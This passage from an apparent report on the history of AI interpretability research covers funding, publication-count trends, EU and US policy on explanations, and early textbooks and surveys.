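Much of the early money came from charities worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe put the charities' grants for mechanistic research in the millions of dollars but do not break the total down by year or recipient. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which offered fellowships to doctoral students.

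A small grant can pay for several months of work on a small model, while a university post takes years to obtain, so a field with few established professors could support many newcomers. But the funders and the researchers they supported shared a concern that could change. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that if people in AI alignment stop believing in mechanistic interpretability, many researchers may leave and some generous resources could disappear.

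Universities support interpretability by paying professors' salaries, funding doctoral students and lending rooms for workshops. This support is easier to overlook because it isn't labeled as money for interpretability. Governments also contribute through universities. For example, Amil Dravid, an organizer of the vision workshop, held a graduate fellowship from the US Department of Energy.

Experiments on the largest open models need more computing power than most university groups have. The publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads, runs these models on shared machines, and researchers send their experiments there using a software package called NNsight. A student could, for example, replace one component's activity and get back the model's changed predictions without loading the model onto a local computer. The New England programs in 2024 and 2025 both included a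 session on NNsight.

This makes outsiders less dependent on a company's computers, but they still depend on its decision to release a model's weights. The nonprofit EleutherAI has reduced that dependence by training and releasing its own family of language models, Pythia, which ICML listed among the resources of value to the community. The Pythia models are much smaller than the leading models, so they are more useful for testing methods than for learning what the newest systems do.

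In 2024, the year Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, the nonprofit EleutherAI released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its researchers planned to continue with the 70-billion-parameter version. A nonprofit could therefore provide tools similar to a frontier lab's, as long as a company had released the model.

Startups are harder to classify. Goodfire, in San Francisco, is a company but not a frontier lab, and OpenAI's interest in acquiring it shows that it could become part of one. Goodfire sponsored the New England workshop in 2026 together with the Enigma Project, a Stanford research initiative on AI and the brain. Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research when the field review came out in January 2025 and at Goodfire when he gave a keynote in Boston that August.

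### Whether "industry-led" is accurate

University researchers and nonprofit staff held most of the organizing positions, and the New England series had no company organizers, so it is wrong to call the organization of the field "industry-led". Charities paid for much of the early training and independent research, and public money supports the largest piece of shared equipment described here. If the frontier labs closed their interpretability teams, these workshops could continue, though with less prominent speakers and fewer job prospects for students.

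The label fits the choice of research topics better. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole community, citing the rush to study sparse autoencoders after *Towards Monosemanticity*. At least five papers at the 2024 ICML workshop were part of that rush. One, by Liv Gorton, used sparse autoencoders to look for missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, the network Olah's group had studied at OpenAI. Company researchers had made both the method and the network popular.

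Researchers outside the companies also introduced methods of their own, such as the logit lens and activation patching. Usually, outsiders contributed methods and trained people, and companies tested the more promising methods on models that nobody else could afford to study or was allowed to inspect.

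## What publication counts show

Publication counts cover more of each field than workshop submissions or team sizes do. By this measure, explainable AI is much larger than mechanistic interpretability, but mechanistic interpretability has recently grown faster. The exact figures depend heavily on where researchers searched and which terms they used.

### Yearly counts

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings, for the names of both fields as quoted phrases. They mentioned no limit on document type. For 2024, "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 publications and "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23.

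Other searches cover more years. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of studies with users, began with a November 2023 search that found 1,655 papers after duplicates were removed. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from the main programs of five conferences: ACL, CVPR, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Their software chose keywords from each paper's title and author-supplied keywords, then merged variants of the same term. The count excludes journals and workshops.

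| Year | Explainable AI, Web of Science | Explainable AI, search for the review of user studies | Mechanistic interpretability, Web of Science | Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | All papers, five conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 3 (2005–2017) | – | – | 2,445 |
| 2018 | 22 | 35 | – | – | 3,614 |
| 2019 | – | 58 | – | – | 5,438 |
| 2020 | – | 138 | – | – | 6,389 |
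| 2021 | – | 291 | – | – | 7,875 |
| 2022 | 934 | 493 | 3 | – | 8,733 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 637 (to mid-November) | 9 | 13 | 12,121 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | – | 23 | 27 | 14,399 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 100 | 19,800 |

A dash means that the source gives no figure, not that there were no papers.

We found no count for 2026, and one made now would be too low because databases take months to add new papers. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) attributed an apparent fall in explainable AI papers in 2025 to this delay.

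The Web of Science figures for mechanistic interpretability are approximate. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 23 papers for 2024 from two different searches, one of which also required the words "machine learning". They also mention an earlier search that returned 24 papers, although their figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35.

### Doubling times

If a field grows at a constant rate, its doubling time is

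*T* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × ln 2 / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁)

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of papers in the years *t*₁ and *t*₂, and ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing ln(*N*₂/*N*₁) by ln 2 gives the number of doublings between the two years, so the formula divides the time that passed by the number of doublings.

For explainable AI in Web of Science from 2022 to 2024,

*T* = 2 × 0.693 / ln(1,963/934) = 1.386 / 0.743 = 1.87 years

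or about 22 months. For mechanistic interpretability in the same database and years,

*T* = 2 × 0.693 / ln(23/3) = 1.386 / 2.037 = 0.68 years

or about 8 months. The five conferences give the same result for 2023 to 2025, since ln(100/13) is 2.040. This agreement is partly luck, because the two counts cover different publications and different years.

When explainable AI was a small field, it grew almost as fast as mechanistic interpretability has. It went from 22 papers in 2018 to 934 in 2022, doubling about every 9 months. Mechanistic interpretability had 23 papers in the same database in 2024, so by this measure it was about six years behind.

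Neither field grew at a constant rate. At the five conferences, the number of mechanistic interpretability papers doubled about every 11 months from 2023 to 2024, and about every 6 months from 2024 to 2025. If the average rate continued, there would be about 770 papers in 2027. Khanbayov and Kurban expect slower growth, to perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

Their forecast is uncertain. They looked for early signs that a topic was about to surge, such as rapid growth at several conferences, and tested these signs on data from 2022. Of the 71 topics with all the signs, only 19 had at least tripled by 2025. The method also missed "interpretability", which more than quadrupled, because it considered only new topics.

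### Growth relative to all AI papers

AI research as a whole also grew. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 14,399 in 2024, an increase of 65%. This table divides the growth of each series by the growth of all papers at the five conferences to show how interpretability grew relative to AI research overall.

| Series | Years | Growth | Doubling time | Growth of all papers | Growth that remains | Doubling time of what remains |
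|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, Web of Science | 2018–2022 | 42.5× | 9 months | 2.4× | 17.6× | 12 months |
| Explainable AI, Web of Science | 2022–2024 | 2.1× | 22 months | 1.6× | 1.3× | 5.7 years |
| Mechanistic interpretability, Web of Science | 2022–2024 | 7.7× | 8 months | 1.6× | 4.7× | 11 months |
| Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | 2023–2025 | 7.7× | 8 months | 1.6× | 4.7× | 11 months |

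The correction greatly reduces explainable AI's recent growth. If the field had grown only as fast as the conferences since 2022, it would have had about 1,540 papers in 2024. It had 1,963, so about 60% of the increase could be expected from the growth of AI research as a whole. Before 2022, explainable AI grew far faster than AI research in general.

Most of the growth in mechanistic interpretability remains after adjusting for the increase in conference papers overall. Its share of the conference papers rose from 0.11% in 2023 to 0.51% in 2025, which is still only about one paper in 200. At its 2023 share, it would have had 21 papers in 2025 instead of 100.

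Only the last row of the table compares papers with others from the same collection. Web of Science also covers medicine and engineering, where AI papers may have increased at a different rate than at the conferences.

The choice of conferences matters less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 at a group of conferences that includes AAAI and IJCAI but not ACL or CVPR. That is a doubling time of three years, close to the 2.7 years for the other group from 2017 to 2025. Counts can differ even for a single conference. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 4,035 papers at NeurIPS in 2024, while *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) puts the number at about 4,500.

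Some of the remaining growth may come from wider interest in the risks of AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while all papers at Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences rose 19%.

### How a count can mislead

Searches for "mechanistic interpretability" also find papers from other fields. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for the phrase in PubMed, a medical database, most of the results were about mechanisms in medicine. One paper combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of glioblastoma, a brain tumor. Even in Web of Science, a search that also required "machine learning" found isolated papers from 2010 onward, a decade before Olah's term was in public use.

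Broad searches bring in even more irrelevant work. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) retrieved 14,676 papers with queries such as "NLP interpretability", then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones, which left 2,009 (14%). One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 papers and agreed with 96% of the model's decisions to keep a paper. A chart of all 14,676 papers would therefore have mainly shown the growth of other research.

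A narrow search has the opposite problem of missing older work that used other names. Web of Science has only two papers from 2017 that match "explainable artificial intelligence". In the same year, the second ICML interpretability workshop and the NIPS symposium had 34 papers between them, but their organizers called the subject "interpretability" or "interpretable machine learning". A count of the phrase is therefore better evidence of when the name spread than of when the research began.

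Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to deal with both problems. Because "xai" has other meanings in research, the search kept a paper only if its title and abstract matched at least two of 20 keywords, such as "explainability" and "saliency". This found 3,101 papers. Jacovi then added papers from other researchers' reading lists and followed citations, which supplied about two-fifths of the final 5,199 papers.

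As a result, published totals for explainable AI differ widely. Shrinivasa and colleagues started with 3,000 records from the database OpenAlex, a round number that may reflect a download limit. They ended with 1,521 papers published since 2016, fewer than Web of Science lists for 2024 alone. They cite two other studies, one with 4,781 papers from Scopus and one with 13,961 from Web of Science. The different years these studies cover are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

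Relabeling can look like growth too. Khanbayov and Kurban found that "pre-trained language models" peaked as a topic at ACL in 2021 and was then absorbed into "large language models". Many researchers presumably continued similar work under the newer name. Interpretability work has also been relabeled. In one survey's title, "mechanistic" replaced "causal" before publication.

Nobody has measured how many of the 100 mechanistic papers in 2025 were relabeled, meaning that they would have appeared anyway under another name. If half of them were, and none of the 13 papers from 2023 were, new mechanistic work would have grown from 13 papers to 50, with a doubling time of 12 months instead of 8. That is still fast, so relabeling would have to be very common to account for most of the growth.

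Other omissions make mechanistic interpretability look smaller than it is. Web of Science does not list the blogs, forums and company reports where much of the early research appeared. Its count of three papers for 2022 leaves out Anthropic's study of induction heads, which was published online that year. Conference counts that exclude workshops also miss many papers. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop accepted 93 papers in 2024, while the main programs of all five conferences had 27 in total.

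In some areas of explainable AI, a count restricted to journals would miss many papers. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data*, a review of work on large biological datasets such as gene measurements, included 405 studies. At least 115 of them (28%) came from two preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review.

Percentage increases can be large when the starting number is small. From 2022 to 2024, mechanistic papers in Web of Science increased by 667% (20 papers), and explainable AI papers increased by 110% (1,029 papers). If the search had missed three mechanistic papers from 2022, their doubling time would be 12 months instead of 8. Missing three explainable AI papers would not visibly change the doubling time for that field.

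### Was there a break when DARPA's program started or ended?

The number of explainable AI papers rose sharply in 2018, the year after DARPA's teams started work. Papers containing the phrase in Web of Science increased from 2 to 22, and the search for the review of user studies found 35 papers from 2018, compared with 3 from the previous 13 years combined. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which counted papers at major AI conferences, also found a large increase in 2018.

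This timing fits the view that DARPA's money made the field grow. A team hired in May 2017 could easily have had a paper ready for a 2018 conference. So few papers were being published that a dozen teams could have written a substantial part of the increase, which would have been impossible by 2022.

However, the number of conference papers had started to rise before the teams began. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* included five papers from 2014, three from 2015, and a steadily rising number from 2016. Part of the rise may be due to a change in vocabulary, since the review notes that researchers may not yet have been using terms such as "explainable AI" in 2014 and 2015.

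Related terms and subjects grew at about the same time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also searched for "interpretable machine learning" and "interpretable artificial intelligence", names that DARPA had decided against. Papers using them increased slowly until 2018, when there were 33, and then much faster. If DARPA had mainly popularized a label, "explainable" should have become more common without "interpretable" doing so too. Explainable AI for biological data also began to grow in 2017, from 12 studies a year to 92 in 2022, although it had little in common with DARPA's test problems. Jacovi found bursts of growth outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021, the first before DARPA had hired anyone.

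AI research in general also sped up. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the number of papers grew faster after 2015 in all five subfields it studied, and suggested deep learning and wider availability of data as causes. Explainable AI could have grown for the same reasons.

The end of DARPA's program in 2021 had no clear effect on publication counts. The search for the review of user studies found 291 papers from that year, 493 from 2022 and 637 from the first ten and a half months of 2023. Growth slowed from 111% in 2021 to 69% in 2022, but it had already begun to slow while the program was running. In Web of Science, growth then rose again, from 36% in 2023 to 54% in 2024. Research takes time to publish, so some papers from DARPA's teams probably appeared after 2021, but this delay can't explain why growth sped up three years later.

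The share of papers that qualified as user studies shows no lasting rise, although DARPA's emphasis on testing explanations with people might have affected that share more clearly than the total. Of the 1,655 papers found by the search, 73 met the criteria for the review of user studies. The share that qualified was 3% in 2020, 7% in 2021 and 4% in 2022. Of the 73, 68 (93%) appeared in 2021 or later, and the review takes this as a sign that such studies are a recent development. But 86% of all the papers found also date from 2021 or later, so most of the concentration reflects the growth of the field.

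Timing alone therefore can't show whether DARPA caused the jump in 2018, contributed to it or funded the subject when it was already starting to grow. The new European rules and the first academic workshops date from 2016, so several possible causes fall within two years of one another. A better test would be to count the papers from 2018 and 2019 that acknowledge money from DARPA's XAI program and see whether the jump remains without them. This test would still miss researchers who took up the subject because DARPA had made it respectable.

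### Did mechanistic work add to the total or replace earlier work?

Mechanistic papers appear to have added to the total. Khanbayov and Kurban found no comparable topic that declined as mechanistic interpretability rose. Within three years, the broader topic "interpretability" reached 4.4 times its 2022 level, while total conference papers rose to at most 2.3 times theirs, so interpretability's share of the papers at least roughly doubled. In Web of Science, explainable AI gained 689 papers between 2023 and 2024, and mechanistic interpretability gained 14.

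In the same conference data, newer topics have replaced some older ones, but this has not happened to explainable AI. Papers on neural machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, while papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. At CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a method of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked in 2023 and declined as a newer method, Gaussian splatting, replaced it.

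Some lines of research could still have replaced others within the field while the totals rose. A paper can have both "interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability" among its keywords, so the same papers may account for part of the growth in both. Work on circuits and sparse autoencoders could also have replaced some work on saliency maps while the broader topic expanded. Rising totals also don't show whether individual researchers switched methods, because newcomers can replace people who leave. Finding that out would require following the same researchers from year to year and recording which methods they used.

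## Did governments lead or follow?

Governments followed in the second wave. The White House called for interpretability research in July 2025, five years after mechanistic interpretability was named. The first wave is harder to judge because the European Parliament adopted a law on automated decisions in April 2016, two months before the first ICML interpretability workshop, while DARPA issued its call for proposals that August, after the workshop.

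Governments can fund research, or they can give companies a reason to want its results by requiring them to explain their decisions. They can also declare interpretability a priority, which may or may not lead to funding or legal requirements. The United States began funding research in 2017 and published guidance on explanations in 2021. The European Union legislated before the European Research Council's grant for explaining AI decisions began in 2019.

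### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It contains three provisions on automated decisions:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorizes. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
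- Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.
- Recital 71 says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals give the reasons for a law and are not binding.

In the legal paper at the first ICML workshop, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They wrote that an explanation would, at a minimum, have to show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a loan applicant could find out which facts counted most, or whether belonging to a minority made approval less likely.

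Goodman and Flaxman used a simulation to show how a model can treat a group unfairly even when its members behave the same as everyone else. Everyone in their simulated population had a 95% chance of repaying a loan, whatever their race. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that chance was above 90%. In samples of 500 people, white applicants always got loans. Non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population, because the sample included too few of them for a precise estimate. An accurate explanation of such a refusal would be about the lender's data rather than the applicant's finances.

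### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. A lender can describe its scoring system before anyone applies, but it can usually explain a refusal only afterwards. In their reading, Articles 13 to 15 required only the general description, and the right to an explanation of a particular decision appeared only in the non-binding recital. Lawmakers had included that right in an earlier draft but left it out of the final binding text, apparently on purpose.

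Selbst and Powles argued later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that both papers had neglected the most relevant words. They said information about a system's logic has to be meaningful to a recipient who probably has no technical training, and useful for something, such as contesting the decision or checking for grounds for a discrimination claim. They concluded that this amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They did not want the law to prescribe a method, because a rule that every explanation must list the main factors might exclude neural networks that people could usefully explain another way.

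A third view was that the right might exist but do little good. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy that leaves individuals to police algorithms. They wanted more attention to other tools, including impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf.

The EU's highest court largely settled the legal question on February 27, 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria had turned a customer down because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she could not afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

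In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert in Vienna had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of other scores, which would have helped a statistician more than the customer.

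The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Companies also cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

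The judgment favors Selbst and Powles, but it leaves companies with a technical problem. An explanation must be short enough for a customer to understand and must also describe what the system actually did. That is easy for a score that adds up five factors. For a large neural network, a short explanation may be wrong about the case in question, as Rudin objected. The judges ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. It follows, as Selbst and Powles had already accepted, that companies cannot lawfully use a technology for a purpose if it cannot provide what the law requires. A bank might therefore respond to the law by choosing a simpler model instead of paying for interpretability research.

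### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, divides the duty to explain AI systems between the companies that develop them (providers) and the organizations that use them, such as banks (deployers). Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

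Article 86 applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* limits it to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, but excludes critical infrastructure. It is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a human took part. If a loan officer reads a model's score and signs the refusal, the applicant can ask what part the score played.

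*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, changed the AI Act's timetable shortly before most of the Act was due to apply. It took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
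| Article 13, for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The right to an explanation therefore began to apply 16 months before the duty to give deployers the information they may need to provide one. It probably has little force in the meantime, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk also do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act covers high-risk systems in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the Act could let a bank keep using its 2026 loan model unchanged and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, though applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR.

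Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to the many countries that had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that several countries had still not appointed theirs. Parliament could require transparency by law, but engineers then had to agree on how transparent a system must be.

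The push for Article 86 came at least partly from consumer groups. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC says it successfully called for the article. Researchers at AlgoSoc welcomed the new right but expected its effect to be limited, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent one.

### NIST's guidance

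The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, treated explanation as a matter of standards. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) reports that a NIST plan of August 2019 already listed explainability among the properties of trustworthy AI. NIST published a draft report on explainability in August 2020, held a workshop in January 2021 and issued the final report that September. The final report (NIST, 2021) sets out four principles, applied here to the refused loan.

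| Principle | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Give evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes | The bank gives a reason for the refusal |
| Meaningful | Give explanations that the individual user can understand | The applicant and the bank's auditor get different explanations |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect how it produced the output | The reason given is the one the model used |
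| Knowledge limits | Operate only where it was designed to, and only when confident enough | The model passes an applicant with an unfamiliar credit history to a person |

The second and third principles can conflict for the same reason the EU court's two requirements can. The third would also rule out a saliency map that looks the same when the network's weights are random, a fault Adebayo and colleagues had demonstrated three years earlier. The fourth resembles DARPA's aim of building systems that describe their own strengths and weaknesses. All four concern the person who receives an explanation, so the report belongs to the first wave. According to Inside Global Tech's summary of the draft, researchers had already developed several kinds of explainable model, so NIST was organizing existing work.

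NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), an excerpt from the framework, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety, privacy and fairness. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), explainability in the framework refers to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose.

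Researchers in the second wave use "explainability" and "interpretability" almost the other way around. Under NIST's definitions, the study of induction heads would count as explainability and a note telling a loan applicant what the score means as interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability had been a named field for more than two years by then, but the framework did not reflect its usage.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, addressed explainability only as a regulatory matter. It encouraged independent agencies to clarify what they expected companies to be able to explain about their use of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

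### A research priority in 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and national security, as Breaking Defense reported. DARPA had given much the same reason for its XAI program nine years earlier, though the concern in 2025 was language models.

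The plan recommends three actions:

- DARPA should lead a program to develop technology for interpretability, control and robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- The government should give these subjects priority in its next strategic plan for AI research, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*.
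- The Defense Department should work with other agencies, including the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, on hackathons in which outside experts test AI systems.

The Institute for Law & AI expected all three to be useful for frontier AI security. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an American Enterprise Institute commentary on the government's plan, nevertheless counted interpretability among the plan's gaps and quoted an Anthropic blog post on how little anyone understands these models. The plan has a section on interpretability, so the criticism makes sense only as a complaint that the government should do more.

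DARPA's XAI program had contracts and a yearly budget, but the plan's recommendations provide neither by themselves. In January 2026, six months after the plan was published, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing on it with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The prepared questions covered what might hinder the recommendations and how the office was coordinating the agencies.

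The British government committed money sooner. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The fund supports many subjects besides interpretability, so it is hard to tell from the total how much interpretability research receives.

Researchers in the second wave had also received some public money before any of these announcements. The publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric was already on the New England workshop's program in August 2024. Researchers had won that support through ordinary science funding, without a national plan that named their field.

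### Whether policy created the research

Each of the main documents had research behind it.

| Government action | Kind | Date | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Law | Adopted April 2016 | Early methods for measuring how inputs influence a model |
| DARPA's call for proposals | Money | August 2016 | LIME, rule lists and the first ICML workshop |
| NIST's four principles | Guidance | September 2021 | Five ICML workshops and most of DARPA's program |
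| AI Act | Law | In force August 2024 | Counterfactual explanations and a yearly conference on explainable AI |
| US AI Action Plan | Priority | July 2025 | Circuits, sparse autoencoders and three company teams |

The GDPR is the best candidate for a policy that came before the research. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, years before the workshops. Both early position papers cite Goodman and Flaxman, which shows that researchers responded to the regulation quickly.

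Yet Goodman and Flaxman wrote that interpretability was already becoming an active area of machine-learning research, and they pointed to a promising method for measuring the influence of each input. They presented the law as an opportunity for this research, which had begun without it.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions share some of their language with the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which was in force for two decades without a research field forming around it. This suggests that a legal duty alone was not enough to create one. The comparison is imperfect because the directive worked only through national laws and set no EU-wide maximum fine, while the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. But by 2016 companies had also started to use models that even their developers could not understand, which gave researchers a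 problem to work on with or without regulation.

The law had a clearer effect on *what* researchers built. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind, and eight years later the EU's highest court accepted that very similar explanations might be enough to comply with it.

No comparable legal demand shaped mechanistic interpretability. A diagram of the circuit behind a loan rejection would probably fail the court's test, as a mathematical formula would, because the applicant could not understand it. The diagram could still help a bank or a regulator check whether the simple explanation sent to the applicant was true.

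## Textbooks, surveys and university courses

Banks and regulators need staff who know the methods to check an explanation. Since 2019, people have been able to learn explainable AI from a textbook. In 2026, university courses on mechanistic interpretability still relied on papers, online reports, and notebooks that combine text with runnable code. Either the field has too little settled knowledge for a textbook, or that knowledge is recorded elsewhere.

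### Molnar's textbook

Christoph Molnar wrote the first wave's main textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and co-wrote the 2020 history that dates the field's takeoff to around 2015. In *Books*, he describes the textbook as a side project that he began in 2017, when he was a statistician in clinical research, and worked on during his free day. He recalls in its introduction that he expected to find plenty of resources on the subject but found only scattered papers and blog posts.

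The first edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning* came out on April 11, 2019, and the second on March 4, 2022, according to *[Book] Interpretable Machine Learning*, a forum post that recommended the book to people working on AI safety. Molnar announced the third edition in the newsletter *Mindful Modeler* on March 13, 2025.

The book starts with models that people can read, such as decision trees, but focuses on methods that work with any model. One is permutation feature importance. To measure how much a loan model depends on income, a researcher shuffles the income figures among the applicants and runs the model again. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, the model relied heavily on income.

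Shapley values, another of the book's methods, divide a single prediction among its causes. Suppose a loan model's average score is 50 and one applicant gets 20. Knowing only the applicant's income, we would expect a score of 30, and knowing only their credit history, 45. The effect of income depends on which fact we consider first:

income first: 30 − 50 = −20

income second: 20 − 45 = −25

The Shapley value is the average, −22.5. The same calculation gives −7.5 for credit history, and the two values add up to the full difference of −30. With more facts, the method averages over every possible order. The answer also depends on which applicants are used to calculate the average score, a problem Molnar discussed in the newsletter in April 2025.

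Molnar self-published the second edition, and the text and code are open source, so readers can suggest corrections online. The third edition added only two chapters on methods, which suggests that the core of the subject had become fairly stable. Molnar says researchers have cited the book thousands of times and instructors use it in class. A Stanford course assigned two chapters in April 2020, a year after the first edition.

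Samek and colleagues edited a more conventional book in 2019, with 22 chapters on explaining deep learning and sections on evaluation, applications and software. An edited collection is weaker evidence of a settled subject than a textbook, because no single author has to reconcile the chapters.

### How two early surveys divided the subject

Survey articles came slightly earlier. In February 2018, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues complained in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that results were scattered and nobody had organized them systematically. That September, Adadi and Berrada offered newcomers an entry point in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* to research they called young and rapidly growing. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues covered about 400 works in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

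Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem each one solves. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first asked whether people can understand the model without help. If people can't, the explanation falls into one or more of six types: text, visualization, local explanation, example, simplification and feature relevance. This table applies both systems to a loan model.

| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
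|---|---|---|
| Train a decision tree to imitate the whole model | Model explanation | Simplification |
| Use LIME to explain one refusal | Outcome explanation | Local explanation and simplification |
| Plot how the score changes with income | Inspection | Visualization |
| Replace the model with a short decision tree | Transparent design | Transparent model |

The main division in both systems is between building an understandable model and explaining one that isn't. They differ mostly in how they sort the explanations.

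Guidotti and colleagues also separated two measures that are easy to confuse. If *b* is the loan model, *c* is the tree that imitates it, and *y* is what really happened to applicant *x*, then

accuracy = share of applicants for whom *c*(*x*) = *y*

fidelity = share of applicants for whom *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)

If a tree correctly predicts repayment for 85 of 100 applicants and agrees with the loan model on 92, its accuracy is 85% and its fidelity is 92%. Rudin worried about cases like the eight applicants on whom the tree and the model disagree, because the tree would give them a false explanation of the model's decision.

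Neither system has an obvious place for a circuit. The closest is the "inspection" category, which includes ways of showing how a model works. Guidotti and colleagues used "reverse engineering" to mean reconstructing an explanation from a model's decisions. Two years later, Olah used it to mean working out the algorithm inside the network.

These surveys organized the field before researchers agreed on its goals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed nine, including trust, fairness and privacy, and found that almost no two papers set out exactly the same ones. They judged Gunning's definition of explainable AI incomplete and proposed one in which whether something counts as an explanation depends on the audience. They also wrote that researchers still lacked general measures of an explanation's quality. Molnar had published the first edition of his textbook six months earlier, even though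 researchers had not settled these points.

### Surveys of the second wave

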